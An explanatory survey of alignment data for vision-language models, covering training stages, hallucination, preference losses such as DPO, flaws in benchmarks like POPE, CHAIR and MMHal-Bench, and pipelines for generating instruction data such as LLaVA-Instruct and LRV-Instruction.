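# Data for Aligning Vision-Language Models: Instruction Generation, Augmentation, Reward Models and Preference Examples

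## How vision-language models are trained and where alignment data enters

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Some papers call VLMs multimodal large language models (MLLMs) or large vision-language models (LVLMs). People use them to describe photographs, read forms and charts, operate software through screenshots and answer questions about medical scans. A VLM gets most of its knowledge from pre-training on very large collections of text and captioned images. Pre-training alone does not make it a good assistant, so developers train it further to follow instructions, keep to what the image shows and answer safely. This later training is called alignment, and the examples used in it are called alignment data.

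### The parts of a model

The usual VLM joins three networks. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A connector, usually a small network that engineers call a projector, converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model takes the converted patches and the question as one sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write the computation compactly. For an image $x$ and a question $q$,

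$$V = E(x), \qquad Z = P(V), \qquad p(a \mid x, q) = f(a \mid [Z;\ \mathrm{emb}(q)])$$

where $E$ is the encoder, $P$ the projector, $f$ the language model, $\mathrm{emb}(q)$ the vectors for the words of the question and $a$ the answer. Their own system is an extreme case of the design. The encoder has about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the projector about 50 million and the language model, GLM-5.2, 743 billion. Less than a thousandth of the system processes the image before the language model takes over, and that language model had trained on text only.

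The strongest current models have moved away from this modular design. *Frontier Vision-Language Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the leading families now pre-train a single network on text, images and often video and audio together. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of integration: late fusion, where a projector attaches an encoder to an already trained language model; mid fusion, where image features enter a backbone that trains jointly on both; and early fusion, where inputs of every kind become tokens in one shared space. Joint training needs far more image-text data and can destabilize the language model early on, as the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) notes. Much of the published research on alignment data, however, uses LLaVA, an open modular model.

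### The stages of training

Image-text pre-training comes first, and its data are mostly captions. In a modular VLM, developers commonly start with a warm-up stage that trains only the projector and keeps the encoder and language model frozen. According to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026), the language model then starts to receive visual features in a compatible form, while both large networks keep what they have already learned. Keye-VL-2.0 goes on to train all the parameters in three further stages. Even the warm-up can use a lot of data, with *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) using about 9.35 million image-text samples, or 15.5 billion tokens.

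Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), follows. Each example holds an image, a question and one good answer, and training raises the probability of that answer token by token. The loss, in the form that *LoopVL* (2026) uses, is

$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\frac{\sum_i \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid x_i, y_{i,<t})}{\sum_i T_i}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $x_i$ is the image and question of example $i$, $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token of its answer, and $T_i$ is the answer's length. The loss includes no answers marked as wrong, and it trains the model to reproduce the training answers, including any invented details.

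In preference training, each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers during training, called rollouts. A reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lee and colleagues, for instance, sample eight rollouts per problem and compare each one's reward with the average for those eight.

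The amount of data varies widely between stages. *LoopVL* used 16.81 billion tokens for instruction tuning and 6 million for RL, though dataset size understates the work in RL because the model generates much of the text itself. Not every model goes through every stage. At the time of the 2025 survey *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues), most multimodal models stopped after instruction tuning. Li and colleagues now consider the later stages among the main differences between a capable base model and a useful one. An and colleagues describe a newer final step, on-policy distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model scores each token.

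### Why models describe things that are not there

Much alignment data for VLMs targets hallucination, meaning statements in the answer that the image does not support. Amirloo, Fauconnier and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs*, trace it partly to the order of training. The language model is first trained on text alone, so it can often continue a sentence plausibly whether or not an image is present.

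Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, illustrate this with a photograph of a beach where women play soccer and men play volleyball. Asked to complete "Some women are playing __ on the beach", a VLM may answer "volleyball", because that word usually follows such a sentence. To find where models fail, they collected cases in which the text alone led to a wrong word, then asked four models simpler questions about the same images. In cases where the models still chose the wrong word after seeing the image, they correctly confirmed what was present (is soccer being played?) 64% to 93% of the time. But they rejected the misleading alternative (are the women playing volleyball?) only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% in cases where the image had corrected the answer. A general tendency to say yes would produce part of this pattern, because yes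 is the right answer to all the confirming questions and the wrong answer to all the rejecting ones. Either way, the result suggests that models need training on plausible but false statements as well as on naming what is present.

Vision-language models can answer many test questions from the text alone. On MMMU-Pro, an exam-style test with pictures, the model of Lee and colleagues scored 56.8% with the images and 42.3% without them, while random guessing gives 12.2%. Some of the score without images is legitimate, because background knowledge is enough to answer some of the questions. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports behavior that is harder to excuse. When leading models were asked about images they had never been given, they confidently described them more than 60% of the time on average. On six standard tests, four leading models kept 70% to 80% of their usual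 accuracy without any image.

Training order cannot be the whole explanation, however, because the models in that study belong to the GPT, Gemini and Claude families, which Li and colleagues place among those that have moved to joint pre-training. Other explanations concern what happens inside the network. *When Images Speak Louder* (2025) reports that image tokens receive less attention than text tokens in the deeper layers. Saini (2026), in *When Language Overwrites Vision*, argues that training pulls the image vectors too close to the text vectors, so that common language patterns override fine visual detail. More attention to the image would not by itself solve the problem in the beach example, since the volleyball is also in the picture.

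### What an alignment example contains

The beach photograph can serve as a preference example. Its parts are:

- the image;
- the question, "What are the women playing?";
- the chosen answer, "The women are playing soccer";
- the rejected answer, "The women are playing volleyball";
- the source of the label, meaning the person, model or rule that put the two answers in this order.

Datasets rarely include a field for the source of the label, but the source determines what the model can learn from the pair. For example, if the judge favors long answers, the model learns from its labels to write longer ones. Other kinds of training use fewer of these parts, or different ones.

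| Training | What an example holds | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Image, question, one answer | The wording of the answer |
| Preference training | Image, question, chosen and rejected answers | Whoever or whatever ordered the pair |
| RL with a reward model | Image, question | Scores from a model trained on earlier preferences |
| RL with checkable answers | Image, question, known correct answer | A comparison with the correct answer |

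There are two ways to obtain a preference pair, which Amirloo and colleagues call ranking and construction. In ranking, a person or a model orders several sampled answers. Construction starts with one answer and produces the other by either correcting errors to get the chosen answer or adding errors to get the rejected one.

Ranked answers are natural text, but they can differ in many ways at once, such as length, tone and number of details, and the label does not show which difference determined the ranking. A constructed pair can differ in a single fact, but the edit may leave traces. According to *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), reward models trained on answers with injected errors learn the patterns that separate edited text from original text, and therefore generalize poorly.

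### Questions that separate the methods

Some methods generate new instructions by having people or a strong model write questions and answers about images. Lee and colleagues had another VLM, Kimi-K3, write 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Generating instructions is the natural way to teach a task that existing data do not cover. Training on a stronger model's outputs is called distillation, and the student inherits the teacher's errors.

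Developers can also create alignment data by altering existing examples, either distorting the image while keeping the question or rewriting the answer while keeping the image. In *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), the same model answers each question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. The first answer is labeled as chosen and the second as rejected. These labels cost almost nothing, but the method assumes that the first answer is better without checking each pair. Its filter removes only identical answers, so a distorted image can still yield an answer as good as the original's, or better.

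Methods also differ in whether an external model scores the answers. The scorer may be a reward model, which is trained to give scores, or a judge model, which is a general model prompted for a rating or a comparison. Scoring scales well, but *DT2IT-MRM* lists its usual weaknesses: judges often have no correct answer to compare against, and they can favor an answer for its position in the prompt or its style.

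A final question is whether the method needs curated human preferences. Zhu and colleagues cite a cost of $3,000 for 10,000 human-evaluated examples, and annotators sometimes disagree. However, people can look at the image themselves, which matters most when the available judge models also hallucinate.

Two later options avoid both the external scorer and the annotator, at least in principle. In self-judgement, the model being trained rates its own answers. When answers can be checked, a rule produces a verifiable reward by comparing the model's final answer with a known correct one. The rule usually ignores the reasoning before the final answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct answer reached by careful reasoning.

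Many methods combine several of these options, so it is often more informative to describe a pipeline step by step than to file it under one heading. For example, the RL stage of Lee and colleagues would count as training on checkable answers, yet one external model produced the reference answers and an external judge decides whether a response matches them. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) takes this step-by-step approach for text models, dividing the work into producing responses, evaluating them and turning the evaluations into a training signal.

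### From preferences to a training loss

The mathematics of preference training comes from text models and carries over if $x$ stands for the image and the question together. Let $y_w$ be the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that each answer has a hidden quality score $r$ and that the probability of preferring $y_w$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. A reward model $r_\phi$ learns such scores from a dataset of pairs by minimizing

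$$L_{\mathrm{RM}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset. Reinforcement learning then looks for a model $\pi_\theta$ that earns high scores without moving far from its starting point:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

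The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally the instruction-tuned model before this step. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the answers of the policy (the model in training) have drifted from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drift. A reward model is reliable only on answers like those it trained on, so without the penalty the policy can drift towards badly written text that still scores well.

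Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the same objective can do without a separate reward model. Their argument starts from the exact solution of the problem above,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer, but it is the same for both answers to a question and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

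$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(x,y_w) - \rho(x,y_l)]\big)\right], \qquad \rho(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The log-ratio $\rho$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more or less likely an answer has become since training began. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2 (about 7 times as likely as before) and the rejected answer has one of −3 (about a twentieth as likely). The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5. Since $\sigma(0.5)$ is about 0.62, the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. At the start of training both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is 0.69, so training has made some progress on this pair. The size of each update also depends on a weight, $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which has fallen from 0.5 to 0.38, so pairs that the model already orders correctly affect the updates less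 as their margins grow.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios, so log-ratios of −1 and −6 would give the same loss of 0.47, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than it was under the reference model. A second weakness, specific to images, is that a model can lower the loss without using the image, even though the image appears in every term of the formula. For example, if the rejected answers in a dataset tend to be longer, the model can lower the loss by learning to write shorter answers. An and colleagues report that plain DPO on multimodal pairs may teach a model such text-only preferences. Some variants of the loss add terms that depend directly on the image.

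### On-policy and off-policy answers

On-policy data are answers sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy data are answers that people or other models wrote. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) uses a looser definition and counts an answer as on-policy if the reference model gives it a non-trivial probability, whoever wrote it. Amirloo and colleagues call a method offline if it collects its preference pairs before training and online if it samples them during training. Answers sampled from the model before training start on-policy but become less so as the model changes.

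The distinction matters for DPO because the solution $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference probability by a factor. If the reference probability is zero, so is the product, however good the answer. Both *P$^2$-DPO* and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) conclude that DPO cannot teach an answer the reference model would never give. Real language models assign every text some probability, so the practical obstacle is that the weight on a pair's gradient shrinks as the log-ratio of the chosen answer grows. Suppose a chosen answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 5% under the reference model, and training doubles each to 10%. The log-ratio is then 69. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and the rejected answer unchanged, the weight falls from 0.5 to about 0.001. Learning from this pair nearly stops, although the probability of the whole answer is still only about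 $10^{-100}$.

Instruction tuning has no reference term and no such weight, so it can make an unfamiliar answer likely. This suggests correcting the model's answers and fine-tuning the model on the corrected versions before running DPO, a remedy Yu and colleagues describe in their survey.

Off-policy pairs can also leave out the errors a model is most likely to make. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) finds that a model's dominant hallucinations remain highly probable after off-policy training, whereas training on rejected answers sampled from the model makes its actual mistakes less likely. But the sampled answers may not include a correct one. If both answers to the beach question say "volleyball", ranking them cannot teach the model to say "soccer", so the correct word has to come from outside the sample.

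## Measuring whether alignment data helped

Developers check whether alignment data helped by running the model on the same public tests before and after training on that data. Some tests measure faithfulness, which is whether the answer's statements match the image. Others measure helpfulness, which is whether the answer does what the user asked in enough detail. A model can improve on one while getting worse on the other.

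| Test | What the model does | How scoring works | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Answers yes/no questions about whether an object is present | Comparison with labels | Faithfulness |
| CHAIR | Describes images | Share of mentioned objects that are absent | Faithfulness |
| Object HalBench | Describes images (300 cases, 8 prompts) | CHAIR rates, with a GPT model helping to find invented objects | Faithfulness |
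| AMBER | Describes 1,004 images; answers over 14,000 yes/no questions | Comparison with detailed object labels | Faithfulness, plus coverage of the image |
| MMHal-Bench | Answers 96 open questions | GPT-4 gives 0 to 6; below 3 counts as hallucinated | Faithfulness, with some credit for informative answers |
| LLaVA-Bench | Answers 60 open questions about 24 images | A GPT-4 judge compares the answer with a reference | Helpfulness |
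| MM-Vet | Answers questions that need knowledge and visual reasoning | A GPT-4 judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 | General ability |

Amirloo and colleagues use MM-Vet mainly to check whether alignment has damaged a model's knowledge and reasoning, since most alignment methods do not try to improve them.

### Yes/no questions and their labels

POPE comes from *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), which criticized caption-based scores for favoring short captions and depending on the wording of the instruction. The usual version uses 500 photographs from COCO, a public collection in which annotators labeled 80 kinds of object. Each photograph has six questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent.

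The three sets of questions differ in how the absent objects are chosen: at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last set, called adversarial, is the hardest because a model that guesses from context will tend to answer yes. Each set has 3,000 questions, but all three share the same images and the same "yes" questions.

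POPE's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's yes answers that are right) and recall (the share of present objects it says yes to). A model that always says yes has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%, although its accuracy is only 50%.

In 2024, Amirloo and colleagues at Apple noticed that most of their models stalled between 86% and 88% on POPE even as other scores improved. They reviewed 100 answers that POPE had marked wrong and found incorrect or disputable labels in as many as 20. One image was labeled as containing no car, but it showed a vehicle that could be called a car or a truck depending on local usage. At 87% accuracy, a fifth of the errors is about 2.6 points, which fits their guess that good models could exceed 90% with those examples removed.

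For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people re-label all 500 POPE images and agree on each answer. Among the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". This imbalance favors models that often answer yes, because they are marked correct on POPE for objects that are not there. InternVL2.5-26B, which answered yes to 54% of the questions, ranked first of 17 models on the old labels and tenth on the new ones. The larger InternVL2.5-78B, which answered yes to 44%, rose from twelfth to second.

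Label errors matter more as models improve, because they make up a growing share of the apparent mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026), which presents a method for deciding when a model needs a closer look at an image, re-graded 234 answers marked wrong on POPE. The label was wrong in 137 cases, the question was ambiguous in 41, and only 56 were real errors.

But correcting the labels does not make the test hard again. Many of the models Neuhaus and Hein tested were right more than 90% of the time both when the object was present and when it was absent, and in *To See or To Please* (2026) seven of nine models scored above 85% on the original POPE. Neuhaus and Hein suggest adding DASH-B, a similar test with harder absent objects.

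### Checking free descriptions

CHAIR, from *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (2018), measures what a model volunteers when it describes an image. A program finds the object words in each description, maps them to COCO's categories and checks them against the labels and the human-written captions for that image. It then computes two rates:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}, \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with at least one absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

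The original CHAIR work combined labels and captions because either source alone missed real objects and made the hallucination rate look too high. CHAIR still cannot detect invented objects outside COCO's 80 categories, or wrong colors, counts or positions. Amirloo and colleagues judged both CHAIR and Object HalBench very noisy. They also found that a better score depended heavily on whether a model had stopped making the particular kinds of error the test can detect.

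AMBER has its own object labels and needs no judge model. It reports a CHAIR score, the share of responses with any hallucination, and coverage, which is the share of labeled objects that the response mentions.

### Scoring better by saying less

A model can lower its hallucination rate simply by describing less. Suppose a photograph contains a person, a dog, a frisbee, a bench and a bicycle, and two models caption it:

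| Caption | Objects mentioned | Invented | CHAIR$_i$ | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A dog is outdoors." | 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| "A person throws a frisbee to a dog, with a bench, a bicycle and a backpack behind them." | 6 | 1 (the backpack) | 17% | 5 of 5 (100%) |

The first caption gets a perfect CHAIR score even though it leaves out most of the picture. Object recall, the share of labeled objects that a caption mentions, measures this omission. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports recall beside CHAIR for this reason. Amirloo and colleagues report recall instead of CHAIR, but recall alone doesn't penalize invented objects, so a model could raise it by listing every object that might plausibly be there.

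*Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (Zou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduced Oriented Pickup Preference Optimization (OPPO), which trains a model to favor a faithful answer more strongly when the image shows the evidence more clearly. On LLaVA-NeXT, OPPO cut the share of AMBER responses with a hallucination from 49.7% to 26.4%, but coverage also fell, from 61.1% to 58.0%, so some of the gain may come from the model saying less. On LLaVA-1.5, the hallucination rate fell from 40.4% to 14.9% while coverage rose from 50.1% to 59.3%, so shorter descriptions cannot explain that improvement.

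In yes/no tests, the equivalent of saying less is answering "no" more often. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the method in *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models*. Its F1 on AMBER's yes/no questions rose from 86.0% to 89.5%, but its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 85.1%. AMBER's F1 concerns questions whose correct answer is "no", so it favors a cautious model. Accuracy also counts the questions where such a model now denies an object that is present. Zhang and colleagues attribute this kind of trade-off to fewer "yes" answers.

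### Judges that cannot see the image

MMHal-Bench covers eight types of question, including counting and comparison. GPT-4 judges each model's answer without seeing the image, using text that includes a human reference answer and a short list of objects in the image. Amirloo and colleagues compared two models' results by hand and disagreed with GPT-4 in 21 of 96 cases.

In one example, the question was how many people an image showed, and the reference answer was four. The model answered four, "a man, a woman, and two children". The judge marked this as a hallucination and gave it 1 point out of 6, because nothing in the text it was given confirmed the extra detail. The judge also made the opposite mistake when it accepted a description of a backpack's side view, which the image did not contain.

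Their corrected version, MMHalBench-Vision, keeps the questions and the grading prompt but gives the image to a newer judge, GPT-4o. This change can reverse whether a model appears to have improved. One of their trained models scored 2.83 with the text-only judge, below the base model's 2.95, but 3.10 with the judge given the image, above the base model's 2.75. Because the judge model also changed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of providing the image, though the researchers found that the new judge agreed more closely with human judgments.

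Another problem is that MMHal-Bench has only 96 questions, so each answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point. Zou and colleagues report that OPPO lowered the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-VL from 27.5% to 25.4%, a difference of about two answers.

### Keeping test images out of training

A high score may also mean that the model was trained on test material. Removing this material from the training data is called decontamination. Developers remove images whose identifiers match those in the test, compare image fingerprints or embeddings to find resized or cropped copies, and search the training text for reworded test questions.

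Checking for overlap between training and evaluation images is particularly important with COCO, which supplies the images for POPE, CHAIR and several widely used preference datasets. COCO's official splits do not prevent this overlap, because POPE draws its images from the 2014 validation set, most of which the 2017 release moved into the training set.

Even without duplicates, training data can give a model practice with the test's format. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a model on about 160,000 yes/no questions about COCO's 80 object categories and then tested it on POPE. Some of the gain from such training may come from learning the form of the question and COCO's labeling patterns. A more informative comparison in the paper uses a model trained only on RefCOCO, where the task is to locate the object that a phrase describes.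 The paper's method still improved the POPE score, whereas ordinary fine-tuning lowered it.

Running the test without its images is another useful check, because Asadi and colleagues found that leading models kept most of their accuracy without them. If a gain appears without images, it did not come from better use of them.

### Running the baselines again

Scores from different papers often cannot be compared, because small choices in the evaluation change them. A CHAIR score, for example, depends on the prompt and the length limit. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) prompts for a detailed description and allows 512 tokens. A tighter limit would leave less room for invented objects. Changing the judge model or the sampling settings can matter as much.

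Zou and colleagues report that the base model LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinates in 40.4% of its AMBER responses, while Zhang and colleagues, who take their baseline figures from earlier papers, report 34.7%. Both report 24.5% for the same model after training with mDPO, an earlier preference method, so mDPO lowered the rate by about 16 points or about 10, depending on which baseline is used.

The remedy is to rerun the base model and every competing method in one pipeline. Zou and colleagues say they did this for all the preference methods they compared, using the same judge and greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. However, their mDPO results are identical to those in Zhang and colleagues' table on all five AMBER and Object HalBench figures that both report. Greedy decoding can reproduce a score exactly, but if that explained the match, the base model's scores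 should match too, and they differ. Some of the figures may therefore come from earlier publications, and readers would need the model outputs to check this.

### Newer tests

Researchers still use the older tests rather than a single replacement. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), they usually report CHAIR and POPE together with probes for particular tasks. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses an expanded version of POPE that adds questions from the A-OKVQA and GQA datasets.

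HallusionBench, now a common addition, has 1,129 yes/no questions. As *ESC* (2026) describes, some have no image, some have an original image and some have an edited one. For example, a chart may reappear with its values changed, so a model answering from memory gets the second version wrong. One of the benchmark's scores, question-pair accuracy, gives credit only if the model answers a question correctly for each version of the image. GPT-4V scored 31.4% when the test was new. In Zou and colleagues' results, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 39.6% before OPPO training and 40.2% after it, compared with 86.3% and 87.0% on POPE. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a small open model that researchers can afford to retrain, so its scores are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

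Other new tests concern text inside images. TextHalu-Bench uses signs and labels that are hard to read or have unexpected wording, and KIE-HVQA uses blurred or partly covered documents such as invoices and identity cards. Zou and colleagues tried four preference methods, and all of them lowered the model's accuracy on KIE-HVQA, from 43.5% to between 27.8% and 31.6%. They suggest that training weakened the model's ability to follow the test's long instructions. The same methods slightly improved accuracy on TextHalu-Bench and changed the average of three general tests by less than half a point, so neither result would have revealed the loss.

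Yu and colleagues complain that most alignment studies test only a few areas, such as hallucination or conversation. They also list tests that target specific weaknesses, such as MMStar and PhD. MMStar contains questions that need the image and are unlikely to have leaked into training data, and PhD includes images that contradict common sense.

### A checklist for reported gains

- Look for object recall or coverage beside every hallucination rate, and for the average answer length before and after training.
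- Check that a helpfulness test and at least one task unlike the training data held steady.
- On POPE, ask for results with corrected labels and for the share of yes answers.
- If a model did the grading, find out whether it saw the image.
- Confirm that the researchers ran the base model and all rival methods themselves, with the same prompt, length limit, decoding and judge.
- Look for a description of how they removed test images from the training data.
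- Convert the gain into a number of answers. On a test of 96 questions, two points is two answers.

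## Writing new instructions and answers about images

Instruction tuning needs many questions about images, each with a good answer. People can write them, but the work is slow and hard to specify, so developers get much of this data from other models. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) established the usual method with LLaVA-Instruct, the dataset used to train the first LLaVA model. Later pipelines mostly keep its basic steps but change what the generating model receives, what it writes or what the developers discard.

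### The LLaVA procedure

The model that writes the data is called the teacher. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (2023) explains that no strong teacher that accepted images was publicly available at the time. Liu, Li and colleagues therefore used a text-only version of GPT-4 and replaced each image with two kinds of text that came with the COCO photographs. Captions written by people describe the whole scene, and bounding boxes give each object's name and the coordinates of a rectangle around it. GPT-4 could interpret the coordinates, but ChatGPT did so poorly.

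The procedure has four steps:

1. The researchers write a few example outputs by hand. These are the only human annotations they add.
2. They send GPT-4 a set of instructions, the hand-written examples and the text for a new image.
3. GPT-4 writes a conversation of several questions and answers, a detailed description, or a reasoning question with its answer.
4. The researchers attach GPT-4's text to the actual photograph and train LLaVA on the result.

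The instructions for conversations tell GPT-4 to answer as if it were looking at the image and to include only questions with definite answers, about things that are clearly present or absent. The resulting dataset has 158,000 examples on about 80,000 images: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. Fine-tuning on this dataset took less than 10 hours on eight A100 processors.

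An even cheaper method pairs an existing caption with a stock request such as "Describe the image concisely," so no teacher is needed to write the answers. Liu, Li and colleagues made 595,000 examples this way, but used them only to train the projector because such data lack variety and reasoning.

### Where an invented detail can enter

The LLaVA paper includes a photograph of people loading luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. GPT-4 received five captions and the coordinates of 12 bounding boxes as text. Horizontal coordinates run from 0 at the left edge of the image to 1 at the right edge, so readers can check GPT-4's description against the text it received.

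| GPT-4's description | The captions and boxes |
|---|---|
| The SUV is in an underground parking area | A caption mentions the underground parking area |
| There are three people | There are three boxes labeled "person" |
| A backpack is near the left rear wheel | No caption or box mentions a wheel |
| Another car is behind the SUV and slightly to the left | The SUV spans 0.26 to 0.79, and the other three cars all start at 0.78 or further right |
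| One suitcase is near the center of the parking area | Its box spans 0.10 to 0.17, close to the left edge of the image |
| There are two backpacks and two suitcases | There are two boxes of each, but one suitcase box lies inside a backpack box and fills 95% of it |

The first two statements have clear support. The detail about the wheel is invented, though it could be true by chance. The stated position of the other car conflicts with the boxes. "Left" cannot mean the driver's left, since the same description puts a bicycle on the left of the vehicle and the bicycle's box is on the left of the image. The luggage count probably repeats an error in the annotations, where one bag seems to have two labels.

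Some of these details appear because GPT-4 had to write a rich description from a sparse record and filled the gaps with what was likely. Others come from its mistakes in converting coordinates into words, or from faulty labels it could not detect. A model trained on many such descriptions learns to include exact positions, even when it has to guess them.

### Teachers that see the image

The obvious fix is to show the teacher model the image. *To See is to Believe* (2023) showed examples of wrong question-answer pairs in LLaVA's data and used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write a replacement dataset called LVIS-Instruct4V. The researchers kept the architecture of LLaVA-1.5, the second LLaVA model, and replaced LLaVA-Instruct with the new data. Mixing the two datasets improved the overall results further. The older data were evidently still useful despite their errors,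 but the mixture was also larger, so the comparison does not show whether variety or quantity helped.

A teacher model with access to the image no longer has to reconstruct the scene from coordinates, but it can still hallucinate. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models confidently describe images they never received, so such teachers may also describe details that aren't in the image.

For some kinds of image, developers can instead make the picture from known facts. The survey *Synthetic Data for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites ChartLlama, whose developers start from a table of numbers, draw a chart from it and generate questions. The table lists every value in the chart, a complete record that photographs lack, so a text-only teacher has the information it needs to answer correctly.

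### Questions about things that are not there

LLaVA's instructions allowed questions about things absent from the image. In one hand-written example, the assistant is asked whether other skiers are visible and answers no. Such questions were too rare to stop models from agreeing with almost anything. LLaVA itself answered yes when asked whether a fridge contained strawberry-flavored yogurt, although the yogurt and strawberries in it were separate items.

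Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning*, built LRV-Instruction to correct this tendency. The dataset has about 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task. The teacher was again GPT-4 working from text, but the text was more detailed. It came from Visual Genome, where each image typically has 21 regions with their own captions and boxes. In the prompt, the researchers warned GPT-4 that heavily overlapping boxes may refer to the same object, which is the problem with the bag in the garage. They also limited answers to fewer than 30 words, to leave less room for made-up details.

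Besides ordinary instructions, GPT-4 wrote misleading ones of three kinds:

- instructions about objects, activities or attributes that the image does not contain;
- instructions that give a real object the wrong attributes, such as blue pants on a woman who is not wearing them;
- instructions with wrong knowledge, such as a changed name, date or event in the caption of a news photograph.

For the misleading instructions about objects, GPT-4 also had to explain what was wrong, so the training answers correct the false premise.

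The researchers tested the data by replacing the LLaVA data in the fine-tuning set of mPLUG-Owl, an early open VLM, with LRV-Instruction. On MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 78% on negative questions and from 62% to 69% on positive ones. The new dataset was larger and more varied as well as more balanced, so these gains can't be attributed to the negative instructions alone.

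A second experiment varied the mixture of positive and negative examples. Trained only on positive examples, the model got almost none of the negative questions right. Trained only on negative examples, it got 10% of the positive questions right, because it had learned to refuse nearly everything. An equal mixture gave the best balance, with 92% on positive questions. Using two negatives for every positive lowered that figure to 87%.

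This training raised mPLUG-Owl's accuracy on POPE from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random. On the adversarial questions, whose absent objects fit the scene, accuracy rose only from 60% to 65%. The model had learned to reject unlikely objects but still accepted many likely ones. It also did worse on wrong attributes, where GPT-4, acting as judge, rated the accuracy of its answers 6.5 out of 10, than on missing objects, where the rating was 8.9.

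Liu, Lin and colleagues also tried replacing Visual Genome's human annotations with captions from GRiT, a region-captioning model. On GQA, a public question-answering test, mPLUG-Owl scored 41% before training on their data, 64% after training on the version built from human annotations, and 60% after training on the version built from GRiT's captions. Most of the improvement therefore does not require expensive human annotation.

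### Open-ended questions and richer answers

A 30-word limit suits factual questions, but it leaves out training on longer tasks, such as explaining a diagram or writing a story about a photograph. *OmniAlign-V* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) adds about 200,000 open-ended examples. Its pipeline selects suitable images, uses GPT-4o to write questions that require more than a short fact, and enriches the answers.

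They were motivated partly by their finding that language models scored lower on text-only tests of human preference after visual instruction tuning, which trains them to handle images. Training on visual data can thus make a model worse at conversation. A dataset made mostly of short factual answers does little to preserve the model's earlier habit of giving explanations.

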